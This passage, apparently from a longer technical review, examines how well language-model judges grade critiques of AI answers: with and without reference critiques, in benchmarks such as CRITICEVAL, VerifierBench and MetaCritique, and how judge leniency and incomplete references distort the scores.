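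The experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-4's leniency came from GPT-4 itself. The human raters saw all the critiques of an answer side by side and had to compare them, while GPT-4 scored each one alone. A person who read only Alpaca's praise might also have given it a 4. In the pairwise test, GPT-4 also saw a second critique, which may partly explain why its results were closer to the humans'. Wang and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders.

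The researchers also used GPT-4 to choose which version of Shepherd to test. They picked three saved versions by hand and kept the one that GPT-4 graded best on 20 examples. This could have favoured Shepherd in GPT-4's later grades, but choosing from just three versions probably gave it only a small advantage.

### What the judge has to know

Wang and colleagues blame some of GPT-4's mistakes on a "knowledge barrier", meaning that GPT-4 didn't know enough to see that an answer was wrong. In their example, someone asks whether any papers have two or more authors with the same full name. The answer gives links to searches for authors called Frank Frank, John John and William William. SelFee and ChatGPT both called it informative. Shepherd's critique, written as if by the person who had asked the question, objected that the request was not for authors with "the same first name, and where they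 have the same last name". GPT-4 gave SelFee a 6, ChatGPT a 4 and Shepherd a 2, though only Shepherd had found the error.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain this. A grader can see without outside facts that a search for Frank Frank finds people whose first and last names match, not two co-authors with the same name. GPT-4 seems to have misread the question in the same way as the answer did. Shepherd's clumsy wording, which begins "I'm not sure", may also have lowered its score.

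A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, whether through ignorance or misreading, will accept praise of the answer and reject correct objections to it. It will therefore be too harsh on critics that find real faults. This may partly explain why GPT-4 raised Shepherd's scores less than the others', although the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

Without a reference, the judge must be able to tell for itself whether the answer is flawed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a lack of knowledge matters when a model judges answers. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items a judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects, on which guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs, the judge scored 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge in its prompt, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. *No Free Labels* (2025) likewise found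 that judges without a reference agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

Judges can still grade some qualities of a critique without knowing whether the answer is right. For code review comments, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports that a model agreed perfectly with human annotators on civility, and with weighted kappas of 0.97 to 0.99 on relevance, conciseness and clarity. However, a comment can score well on all four qualities even if it is wrong about the code.

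A judge can also check a critique's consistency without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether each judge's critique of an answer supported its verdict. This check catches a critic that describes a serious fault and then passes the answer. It would not catch the praise of the clay recipe, because the reasons given there support the verdict.

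Even a judge given the right answer can misread a critique. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a football team plays 22 games and wins 8 more than it loses, and the answer being critiqued is that it won all 22. The critique begins "The answer is correct", then calculates that the team won 14. GPT-4 was given the true answer, 15, but still gave the critique a 5 because it "clearly confirms that the answer is wrong".

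### Leniency in newer judges

More recently, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges without a reference still tended to give wrong answers too much credit, in tests covering three languages. In some settings, adding a reference changed as many as 85 per cent of their correct-or-incorrect decisions, and a comparison with a sample of human grades showed that the changes were generally for the better. These judges graded answers rather than critiques, so the study shows only part of the problem, but a judge that accepts a wrong answer has no basis for accepting a critique that rejects it.

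In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested judges directly on critiques. They collected 366 faulty Python programs by school students and had 14 models write comments to help the students fix them. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled all 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 invalid, including 91 that referred to code not in the student's program.

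Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but typically rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". It is hard to see in raw agreement with the experts because so few of the comments are invalid. A judge that accepts 96 per cent of the valid comments and rejects 25 per cent of the invalid ones agrees with the experts about 91 per cent of the time, while a judge that accepts every comment agrees with them 92 per cent of the time.

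Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5 per cent of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but it accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid ones, the fewest of any judge. At these rates, only about one in five of the comments it rejects is invalid. A teacher who used it as a filter would remove about half of the bad advice and much more good advice.

These judges had no independent reference. Besides the program and the comment, their prompt included test results and the critic's own corrected program. If the critic had misunderstood the exercise, its correction and its comment could share the mistake, and a judge comparing them would find that they matched. The prompt also presented the critic as a teaching assistant, which might encourage agreement, although it included a warning that the comments "may be invalid".

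Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2 per cent of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected to it. This caught 30.9 per cent of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid ones, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. No voting rule can catch a comment that every judge accepts, which happened with about a quarter of the invalid comments (26 per cent in the paper's text, 29 per cent in a figure caption).

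The study covers one kind of task, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier, so it can't establish how lenient the latest judges are. Leniency also varies between newer models, as it did among the three judges in Pereira and colleagues' code-review study.

Some judges are too strict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judges assigned error labels to model-written code comments more often than human experts did, and were especially prone to calling a comment too generic or lacking in detail. The task may explain part of the difference from Jain and colleagues' results, since a list of possible errors can prompt a judge to look for each one. These judges were also more reliable when an error was explicit and easy to verify on the surface, which fits the pattern that judges do worst when they must work out for themselves what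 is wrong.

A newer set of human grades could be used to test judges on critics that make many more mistakes. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had data scientists grade 1,131 critiques in which models flagged errors by AI agents doing customer service and data analysis. The graders found 555 "spot on". Another 289 flagged the right step but gave poor reasons, and 287 flagged a step that contained no error. Pisupati and colleagues leave testing automated judges on these critiques to future work. A judge that accepted 96 per cent of the fully correct critiques and rejected 25 per cent of the rest would agree with the graders only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent on the students' programs.

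## Grading against a reference critique

A judge given a reference critique doesn't have to identify the answer's flaws on its own, so the grade depends more on the contents of the reference and less on the judge's own knowledge.

### How the method works

Lan and colleagues estimated that writing the 3,608 reference critiques in their benchmark from scratch would have cost more than $28,000 at Shepherd's rate and taken 1,350 hours, or about 22 minutes per critique. They had GPT-4-turbo write drafts instead and paid people to revise them, partly to reduce the cost and partly because, in a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or serious faults. GPT-4's drafts were more thorough, though they contained errors that a reviser had to remove.

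A draft can also limit what the reviser looks for. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts inevitably influenced their annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat and question answering. Someone who reads a fluent list of four faults may not search for a fifth, so the final reference may omit a fault the drafting model missed.

The judge needs instructions on how to compare the critique with the reference, because it could count shared findings, weigh overall usefulness or look for similar wording.

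Researchers then tie the grading scale to the reference. Lan and colleagues gave every reference a fixed score of 8 out of 10, so a 6 means a critique is somewhat worse than the reference and a 9 means it is better. Scores based on different references are comparable only if the references are equally good, because an 8 is easier to earn against a poor reference. Researchers can also define each grade by which of the reference's findings the critique contains.

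The praise of the clay recipe becomes easy to grade if the judge has the human annotator's critique as a reference. The reference points out the wrong powder, so the judge only has to see that the praise doesn't mention it.

### CRITICEVAL

In their 2024 benchmark, Lan and colleagues had the same judges grade the same critiques with and without a reference critique, so their results are still useful even though the models are now several generations old.

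The benchmark covers nine tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful replies, maths solved in words, maths solved in code, and coding with and without the results of running the program. For each task, the researchers took about 100 questions from existing test sets and collected model-written answers of low, medium and high quality. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references with access to the correct answers to the maths and coding problems. Annotators looked up facts online for chat and question answering, and supervisors checked a 5 per cent sample of the finished work. The annotators' average revision rate was 25 per cent for critiques of a single answer, 35 per cent for comparisons of two answers and 48 per cent for corrected answers.

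To test the judges, three people graded critiques by four models. Lan and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores, multiplied by 100. These are the results for the 564 critiques in the development set:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.88 | 19.88 |
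| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.28 | 16.38 |

The average human level was 79.03, so the references closed about 60 per cent of the gap between GPT-4-turbo and the human raters. Part of this gain may come from shared standards, because annotators followed the same protocol to revise the references and to grade the critiques. GPT-3.5-turbo hardly benefited, which suggests that a judge needs some ability of its own to use a reference on these tasks.

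In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the answer is a long, repetitive list of vegetables. The critique is one sentence: "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without the reference and a 2 with it. The reference also criticises the wrong ingredients, the repetition and the lack of instructions, and suggests how to fix them.

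In this case, the reference provided a standard of completeness rather than missing knowledge. When GPT-4 graded the critique without the reference, its explanation already described koldskål correctly and noted that the vegetables didn't belong. Lan and colleagues consider the score of 2 more reasonable, but it is arguably too harsh for a critique that correctly identifies the main fault. On Shepherd's scale, the right verdict alone would have earned at least a 4 out of 7.

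In another example, someone asks for music from the 1920s, and the answer suggests "In the Mood", which Glenn Miller recorded in 1939. The critique accepts the suggestion and asks for more background on the song. GPT-4 was given a reference that included the date, and it gave this critique a 2.

Lan and colleagues also tested the method on comparisons of two answers and on corrected answers. Three people graded 450 texts by five models, including texts of both kinds. With references, GPT-4-turbo's correlation with the human grades was 70.27 for comparisons (human level 76.55) and 82.10 for corrections (human level 87.04). The result for corrections is weaker evidence of how well a judge can grade critics, because a corrected answer isn't a critique. The researchers didn't repeat either test without references, so the results don't show how much the references helped.

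The average correlation across all the tested judges is much lower. It was 3.12 on the five language tasks and 23.06 on the four maths and coding tasks. On translation it was −2.93. These averages include many small models that could barely do the task, so they don't describe GPT-4-turbo. Each task also had only 60 or 72 critiques. With 60, a judge that guessed could easily score 13 points above or below zero.

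The difference between language and maths is still striking, because critics did worse on maths and code. Their critiques of single answers averaged 3.19 out of 10 on those tasks and 4.92 on the language tasks. A likely explanation for the difference is that a critique of a faulty program is easy to grade, even if it was hard to write, because it either finds the bug or doesn't, whereas a critique of a chat reply can be right in several ways, and people may disagree about which matters most.

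The overall correlations may also overstate how well the judges grade. The mean of the nine task averages is about 12, but elsewhere the paper gives an average of 22.97 for the same kind of grading, possibly because the higher figure combines critiques from all nine tasks. A judge could then raise its correlation by recognising that critiques of translations are generally better than critiques of programs, even if it can't tell a good critique of a translation from a bad one.

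The researchers also tested whether critiques with higher grades led to better revisions. They had InternLM2-20B revise maths and coding answers using critiques from three sources. It solved 7 per cent of the problems with critiques from Llama2-70B, 10 per cent with its own and 51 per cent with the reference critiques. The three sources rank in the same order by grade, but the large gain from the reference critiques is weak evidence that the judge grades accurately. GPT-4-turbo had the correct answers when it drafted those critiques, and although annotators removed direct mentions of the answers, the critiques could still have conveyed much of the solution.

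GPT-4-turbo was the best critic, with an average of 7.84 for critiques of single answers, but it had also drafted the reference critiques. InternLM2-20B came next among the main models with 6.03, and the weakest, Llama2-7B, had 3.44. The most common failing was to miss errors or useful suggestions.

### Expert notes and a weaker judge

In VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests critics, the judge has a much narrower task. The benchmark contains 888 model-written proofs. The selection favoured proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so many of the errors are plausible.

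Experts examined each proof step by step. They wrote a comment on its validity, recorded the first fatal error (one that breaks the argument) and listed any earlier recoverable errors (ones that a small correction would fix). They continued past recoverable errors because model-written proofs often contain one before the fatal error. The experts could see several models' assessments of the proof, but were told not to trust them by default.

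The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. It receives the problem, the proof, the critique and the expert's notes, along with instructions not to re-grade the proof. A finding by the critic counts as a match only if it points to the same step as the expert, gives materially the same reason and is supported by the proof's text. The judge then assigns one of four levels.

One proof in the benchmark argues that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The expert found a fatal error in step 9, where the proof assumes without justification that a shortest curve exists. There was also a recoverable mistake about signs in step 5. Critiques of this proof could earn these scores:

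| Level | Score | What the critique does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | Identifies both errors and raises no significant false objection |
| Basic match | 0.75 | Identifies the error in step 9 but misses the one in step 5 |
| Poor match | 0.5 | Rejects the proof only because of the signs in step 5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | Accepts the proof |

The judge agreed with experts 96.7 per cent of the time. The researchers describe the task as relatively straightforward once the judge has the expert's notes. They don't report a kappa or the number of critiques in this check, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement could be due to chance. Telling a wrong verdict from the other levels is also almost mechanical, since the judge only has to check whether the critic listed any substantive errors.

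The same model does badly at the tasks it helps to grade. As a prover, gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5 out of 100 on undergraduate problems and 2.2 on problems from doctoral qualifying exams. As a critic, it scored 47.9 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, while the best critic scored 65.1. It accepted 95 per cent of the valid proofs but scored only 32 per cent on the invalid ones. A model can therefore grade critiques it couldn't have written, provided the reference is good and the comparison is specific.

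This result may not conflict with GPT-3.5-turbo's failure to benefit from references in the earlier benchmark, because gpt-oss-120b is a much newer and stronger model and only had to match steps and reasons. GPT-3.5-turbo had to score overall quality on tasks as different as translation and coding.

The experts' notes also make it possible to compare verdict-only grading with grading of the reasons. These are the critics' accuracies on invalid proofs under the two methods, in per cent:

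| Critic | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Across all 11 critics, the average drop was 12.3 points. GPT-5.5-xhigh dropped 18.2 points and lost its narrow lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the fewest invalid proofs but dropped only 2.9 points, so its reasons were usually right when it did object. Grading against an answer key with only verdicts would not have shown how often the critics' reasons were right.

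The drop understates how often the reasons fell short, because a critique with the right verdict gets at least 0.5 even if every reason in it is wrong. If the second column is an average of the match scores, as the scoring rules suggest, GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections averaged about 0.75, so at least half of them must not have been exact matches.

Experts only had to annotate each proof once. Eleven critics each wrote four critiques per proof, so the judge could grade about 39,000 critiques using 888 sets of notes. The researchers also used the judge's grades as the reward for training their own critic.

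### Reference quality and judge strength

Two studies of judges that grade answers, not critiques, show how much a good reference can make up for a weak judge. *No Free Labels* used 160 finance questions, which professionals wrote and answered at a cost of about an hour per question, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 model-written answers as right or wrong. Judges then saw pairs of one right and one wrong answer and had to choose the right one, with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with a human one. These are the kappas with the experts for the strongest judge and a much smaller one:

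| Judge and questions | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, questions it could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it could answer | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it could not answer | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The judge graded worse with its own reference than with none on questions it couldn't answer. With a human reference, the small judge could do better overall than GPT-4o without one. This matters most for critiques of difficult answers, where a judge is likely to misunderstand the problem the same way the critic did.

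A reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's, which experts had checked. Without a reference, the average was 0.46. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers altered the human reference to make it wrong, so the judges did worse with an incorrect reference than with none. The researchers recommend at least checking every reference. They checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 maths and reasoning questions and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

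Judges sometimes overruled a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly. More often, a judge that accepted an answer contradicting the reference had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two agreed. An instruction not to re-grade the proof, like the one for VerifierBench, reduces the risk of such mistakes but makes the judge less likely to correct an expert's error. It makes sense if the experts are much more reliable than the judge.

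*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested 11 judges on five sets of answer pairs, using references written by GPT-4o. It measured accuracy as how often a judge chose the answer that people preferred. Judges averaged 72.3 per cent with a basic prompt and no reference, and 74.0 with a similar prompt that included a reference but little guidance on how to use it. Accuracy rose to 79.1 when the prompt gave detailed instructions to check facts against the reference and compare how well each answer did the task. Some of the gain came from better instructions in general, since the researchers' own reference-free prompt scored 73.7.

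Weaker judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1 per cent with the basic prompt to 77.5 per cent with the reference, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2 to 85.9. One judge, Qwen-2.5-14B, did slightly worse with the reference than with the improved reference-free prompt. A reference helps a strong judge only if it is better than one the judge could have produced itself, and Shi and colleagues found that frontier judges did improve with references edited by people.

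These results apply only partly to critiques. A finance question usually has one right answer, so a correct reference settles whether another answer is right. But an answer being critiqued can have many faults, and a correct reference critique may leave some of them out.

### Real flaws missing from the reference

Suppose the reference for the clay recipe lists only one error, the wrong powder. One critic correctly objects that "look till it is the right consistency" should say "cook", and another wrongly objects that the recipe contains no water. Neither objection is in the reference, so a judge that only matches findings against it will treat both as false alarms.

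Benchmarks with planted errors are especially prone to this, because the original texts may already have had faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested reviews of 30 documents in which a model had planted 150 errors. The study had no independent list of the documents' other faults, so correctly reporting one counted as a false positive and lowered the reviewer's measured precision.

In some benchmarks, most of the apparent false alarms may be of this kind. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that scientific papers don't acknowledge, and examines 100 of the system's findings that the judge hadn't matched to the reference. It classed 40 as real limitations that were more specific than the reference, such as one missing experiment where the reference mentions insufficient experiments in general. Another 27 were plausible limitations that nobody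 had recorded, 20 were limitations that the reviewed paper had already stated, and 13 were factually wrong.

The researchers, who were assessing their own system, judged only that the 27 unrecorded limitations seemed reasonable. But even if all 27 were wrong, false claims would account for only 40 of the 100 apparent errors.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar check on judges that look for errors in answers based on source documents. Its researchers induced a particular false claim in some answers and counted a flag as a false positive if the answer had avoided that claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the judge had found a different error, such as an answer linking new lease-accounting rules to the wrong American regulator. Two were mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high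 as about 11 per cent.

If a reference critique omits real flaws, a better critic can score below a worse one, because each real flaw a critic reports that isn't in the reference lowers its measured precision. Suppose an answer has eight real flaws and the reference lists four. One critic reports three of the listed flaws and two that don't exist, so three of its five findings match and its measured precision is 60 per cent. A better critic reports the same three, the four real flaws that the reference omits, and one that doesn't exist. Seven of its eight findings are true, but only three match, so its measured precision is 38 per cent.

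Instructions to stay close to the reference can add to the problem. Shi and colleagues told their judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This helps keep padding out of answers, but in a critique the extra content may be the most valuable finding.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to measure only how many of the known flaws a critic finds and ignore its other claims. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this with errors that a model inserted into scientific papers. A critic then isn't penalized for finding real flaws that aren't on the list, but it isn't penalized for inventing flaws either, so a critic that objected to every sentence could score very well. Users' downvotes on comments gave some evidence about precision, but the researchers had no expert's list of the real errors.

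The researchers audited a sample of the inserted errors and found that only 82.5 per cent were valid, so the measure of known flaws can deny a critic credit for failing to report something that isn't wrong. They also warn that a model may insert errors that other models notice easily, which would make critics look better than they are at finding the errors experts care about.

A second judge can assess the findings without the reference. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, judges also read each paper and voted on whether each of the critic's findings was a real problem. The researchers call the result a rough estimate of precision because they had no human grades to compare it with.

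Having the judge assess unmatched findings brings back the weaknesses of reference-free grading. Suppose that 67 of 100 unmatched findings are real, and that the judge is as lenient as many of those that graded comments on students' programs, accepting 96 per cent of valid findings and rejecting 25 per cent of invalid ones. It would accept about 64 real findings and 25 false ones, giving an estimated precision of 89 per cent for these findings. Strict matching would count them all as wrong and give zero. The true figure is 67 per cent, but the judge's estimate alone wouldn't show that.

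Researchers can also write grading rules that allow for findings missing from the reference. The code-review benchmark in which three experts labelled comments had a separate category for valid suggestions other than the known bug, but its judges disagreed widely about what belonged there. Lan and colleagues let the judge give a score above 8 if it rated a critique better than the reference. To do so, the judge has to assess whether the additional points are true, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary.

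In one of Lan and colleagues' translation examples, GPT-4 judged a critique partly on points that weren't in the reference. The critic had complained about the translation of "jazz idioms", which the reference didn't mention, and GPT-4 accepted the complaint as correct. It then faulted the critic for missing a problem with the same phrase in the other translation, though the reference had missed it too. The final score of 4 doesn't show how much of it reflects the reference and how much reflects GPT-4's own opinion of the translations.

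VerifierBench makes a narrower exception. Experts don't have to list errors after the first fatal one, so the judge doesn't count a critic's objection to a later step as a false positive just because the expert's notes don't mention it. The judge can still penalise the objection if the proof's text doesn't support it. An objection to an earlier step that the expert didn't mark counts as a false positive even if it is right.

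That rule is easier to defend for proofs than for chat replies, because experts checked each step and can often settle whether it is valid. They still have to decide how much detail a proof needs. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 proofs that the experts accepted. The researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, often about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. A stricter expert might have agreed with some of these objections.

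The most reliable remedy is to have people review the unmatched findings, as in *Tree-of-Concerns* and *Eval-Pair Matrix*. Reviewing a sample is enough to estimate how many are real, but not to correct the grade of every critique. The review also has to be repeated for each new critic, since a stronger one will tend to find different flaws.

Researchers could add the confirmed flaws to the reference so that later critics get credit for finding them. Lan and colleagues planned something similar, replacing a reference whenever a newer model wrote a better critique. But each change to the reference changes what a score of 8 means, so the judge would have to regrade the earlier critics before anyone could compare them with newer ones.

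## Checking a critique claim by claim

Matching a critic's findings to a reference critique shows which of the listed flaws the critic found, but not whether the critic's other findings are real. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes MetaCritique, which checks the two separately. It splits critiques into atomic information units (AIUs), the smallest claims that still make sense on their own, and has a judge rule on each.

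### How MetaCritique works

GPT-4 carries out four steps:

1. It writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits the critic's critique and the reference critique into AIUs.
3. It compares each of the critic's AIUs with the question, the answer and the reference answer, and rules it true or false. Precision (P) is the share that are true.
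4. It decides whether the critic's critique states or implies each AIU in the reference critique. Recall (R) is the share that it covers.

The overall grade is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a critique makes 8 claims, of which 6 are true, and covers 3 of the 5 claims in the reference. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 3/5 = 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one. A critique with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20 has an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.60.

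The two checks need different information. To judge whether a claim is true, GPT-4 has to understand the problem, and its instructions warn that the reference answer may contain flaws too. To check coverage, it reads only the critique and one claim from the reference. For example, if a critique says a news summary lacks details such as the victim's age, it covers the claim that the summary should give the dead person's age.

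Keeping the checks separate helps when the reference is incomplete. In the earlier example, the reference listed only four of eight real flaws, and strict matching ranked the better critic below the weaker one. Both critics found three of the four listed flaws, so both have a recall of 0.75. If each flaw is one claim and the judge recognises the unlisted ones as real, the better critic's precision rises from 0.38 to 0.88 and its F1 is 0.81, above the weaker critic's 0.67. The ranking is now correct, but it depends on the judge's ability to recognise real flaws without the reference.

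One of the paper's examples shows a weakness. The question says that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and asks who is in bed. The answer wrongly picks Kevin, even though its explanation says that Nick is in bed. A critique by the model Vicuna-33B calls the answer correct and asks for a clearer justification. GPT-4 split this critique into seven claims and judged five true, including the claim that Nick is injured and confined to bed. It also judged that the critique covered two of the reference's five claims. One of these was that the model should interpret the question's context correctly, which the critique hardly implies.

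These figures give a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper gives 10/39, apparently because it omits a factor of 2.) On Shepherd's 1-to-7 scale, the wrong verdict would limit the critique's score to 2. But the critique's F1 is only about seven points below the average for model-written critiques in the study, because true statements that nobody disputes count as much as the false verdict. Adding trivial true claims can therefore raise a critique's F1.

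### Accuracy on single claims

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions with flawed answers from Shepherd's data. The questions covered general question answering, reasoning, summarisation and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). The researchers left out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors takes special tools. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by models drawn at random from a pool of eight, for a total of 300 critiques. The human-written critiques averaged 3.3 claims, the model-written ones 8.1 and GPT-4's references 7.0.

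Two postgraduate students then did the same true-or-false and covered-or-not tasks as GPT-4, and a third reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of claims on which GPT-4 matched these labels. The "human" column gives the same percentage for another student, who labelled 100 randomly chosen claims. The last column, calculated from the published totals, gives it for a judge that assigns every claim the more common label.

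| Task | GPT-4 | Human | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, human-written critiques | 89.1 | 90 | 87.6 |
| Truth, model-written critiques | 88.0 | 86 | 71.9 |
| Coverage, human-written critiques | 85.5 | 86 | 51.3 |
| Coverage, model-written critiques | 86.8 | 85 | 53.3 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the student, whose results have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. The first row is weak evidence that GPT-4 can check facts, because people rarely made false claims. A judge that called every claim true would have got 290 of the 331 right, and GPT-4 got 295. Without the reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy was 86.4 per cent on these claims, slightly worse than calling them all true, and 81.5 per cent on the model-written critiques.

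An accuracy of 88 per cent also leaves plenty of room for error in the grade of a single critique. If the errors are independent, GPT-4 will label all eight claims of a typical model-written critique correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. Some errors cancel out, since accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one leaves the precision unchanged. Each error matters more when a critique makes fewer claims. In a critique with three claims, one wrong label changes the precision by 33 percentage points.

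### Agreement on whole critiques

Sun and colleagues next calculated an F1 for each critique from the students' labels and used it as the human score. These are the Pearson correlations with that score:

| Method | Human-written critiques | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 score | 0.508 | 0.390 |
| MetaCritique F1, open models | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| MetaCritique precision, GPT-4 | 0.355 | 0.667 |
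| MetaCritique recall, GPT-4 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| MetaCritique F1, GPT-4 | 0.841 | 0.886 |

MetaCritique did much better than the single score, even with open models that were less accurate than GPT-4 on individual claims. On human-written critiques, recall alone did as well as F1, so checking whether the claims were true added nothing to the correlation. Checking did help on model-written critiques, which contain more false claims.

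These correlations are much less impressive than they look, because nobody graded a whole critique. The students labelled claims that GPT-4 had extracted, using references that GPT-4 had written, and MetaCritique's formula turned their labels into a score. The human and MetaCritique scores therefore differ only in the labels, and GPT-4 agreed with the students on about 87 per cent of those, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

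GPT-4 had no such advantage when it gave a single score. It had to grade on Shepherd's scale, which puts the verdict first, and it saw neither the reference answer nor the reference critique. If it gave the critique about Kevin and Nick a 2, it would be following its instructions, but the score would still count against it in a comparison with F1. The correlations of 0.508 and 0.390 partly measure the difference between two definitions of a good critique. They don't show how well either method predicts the grade a person would give after reading the critique.

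Sun and colleagues checked the quality of GPT-4's reference critiques. Human raters gave them an average of 6.56 out of 7, but on a version of Shepherd's scale, which rates whether a critique highlights the most important errors. A critique can score 7 and still omit several lesser flaws, so these ratings don't establish that the references are complete, as measuring recall requires. GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques without seeing its own reference answers, so any error it missed in an answer would be missing from the reference critique too.

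The effect of the references is clearest in the paper's ranking of critics, where GPT-4 did the labelling:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-J | 76.43 | 70.65 | 71.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.79 | 64.27 | 68.72 |
| UltraCM | 73.64 | 66.77 | 67.79 |
| Human annotators | 83.19 | 60.65 | 64.02 |
| SelFee | 69.56 | 51.05 | 54.22 |

People made the fewest false claims but came fourth out of five, because their critiques covered fewer of the points in GPT-4's reference critiques. A person who names the one error that matters and stops will miss the general advice GPT-4 tends to add, such as the remark about interpreting the context correctly. GPT-3.5 may also have had an advantage. For the 300 test critiques, it received the same prompt GPT-4 had received for the references, so it was likely to make the same kinds of points.

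The gap between people and GPT-3.5 also depends on how F1 is averaged. The table averages the F1 scores of individual critiques, which penalises a critic whose critiques vary a lot in coverage. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall instead would give people a score of 70.2 and GPT-3.5 a score of 71.6, reducing the gap from 4.7 points to 1.4.

An experiment with revised answers gives more independent evidence. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, using a different model-written critique each time, and then people and GPT-4 separately chose the better revision. The critique with the higher MetaCritique score usually led to the better revision. This supports the claim that the method can choose the better critique, although GPT-4 may have fixed some errors that the critiques didn't mention.

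A comparison with experts' own judgements would be a more direct test. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (2025) introduced DeCE, a method for grading answers in expert fields such as law that also scores precision and recall separately. *Thomson* (2026) reports a test of DeCE against four legal experts. A judge that gave a single score correlated at only 0.35 with the experts, while DeCE correlated much more strongly. The result is encouraging for claim-by-claim grading, but it comes from DeCE's own developers and concerns answers, not critiques.

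DeCE's developers also chose a different balance, reporting results with F2, a version of the formula that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The critique with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60 has an F2 of 0.625, compared with an F1 of 0.67. If its precision and recall were swapped, F1 would stay at 0.67, but F2 would rise to 0.71.

### Splitting or better instructions

MetaCritique's lead over the single score could come entirely from the references or the detailed instructions rather than from splitting the critique. In the CRITICEVAL tests, a reference critique brought GPT-4-turbo's grades closer to those of human raters without splitting. *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges for Benchmark-Style Reference-Support Classification* (Zhang, 2026) tested splitting with these other differences largely removed.

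Zhang's judges compared each answer with a reference answer and classified it as supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt told the judge to split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. The other told it to assess the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. Both prompts gave the same information and similarly detailed instructions. The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question.

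Splitting the answer had a small advantage on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, where it was between 0.5 and 3.3 points more accurate with the three main judges. Assessing the whole answer was better on the other two datasets. The gap was largest on ASQA, which consists of ambiguous questions that need several pieces of information. A further prompt, which split the reference instead of the answer, did best of all there. These are the accuracies on ASQA in per cent:

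| Judge | Split the answer | Assess as a whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
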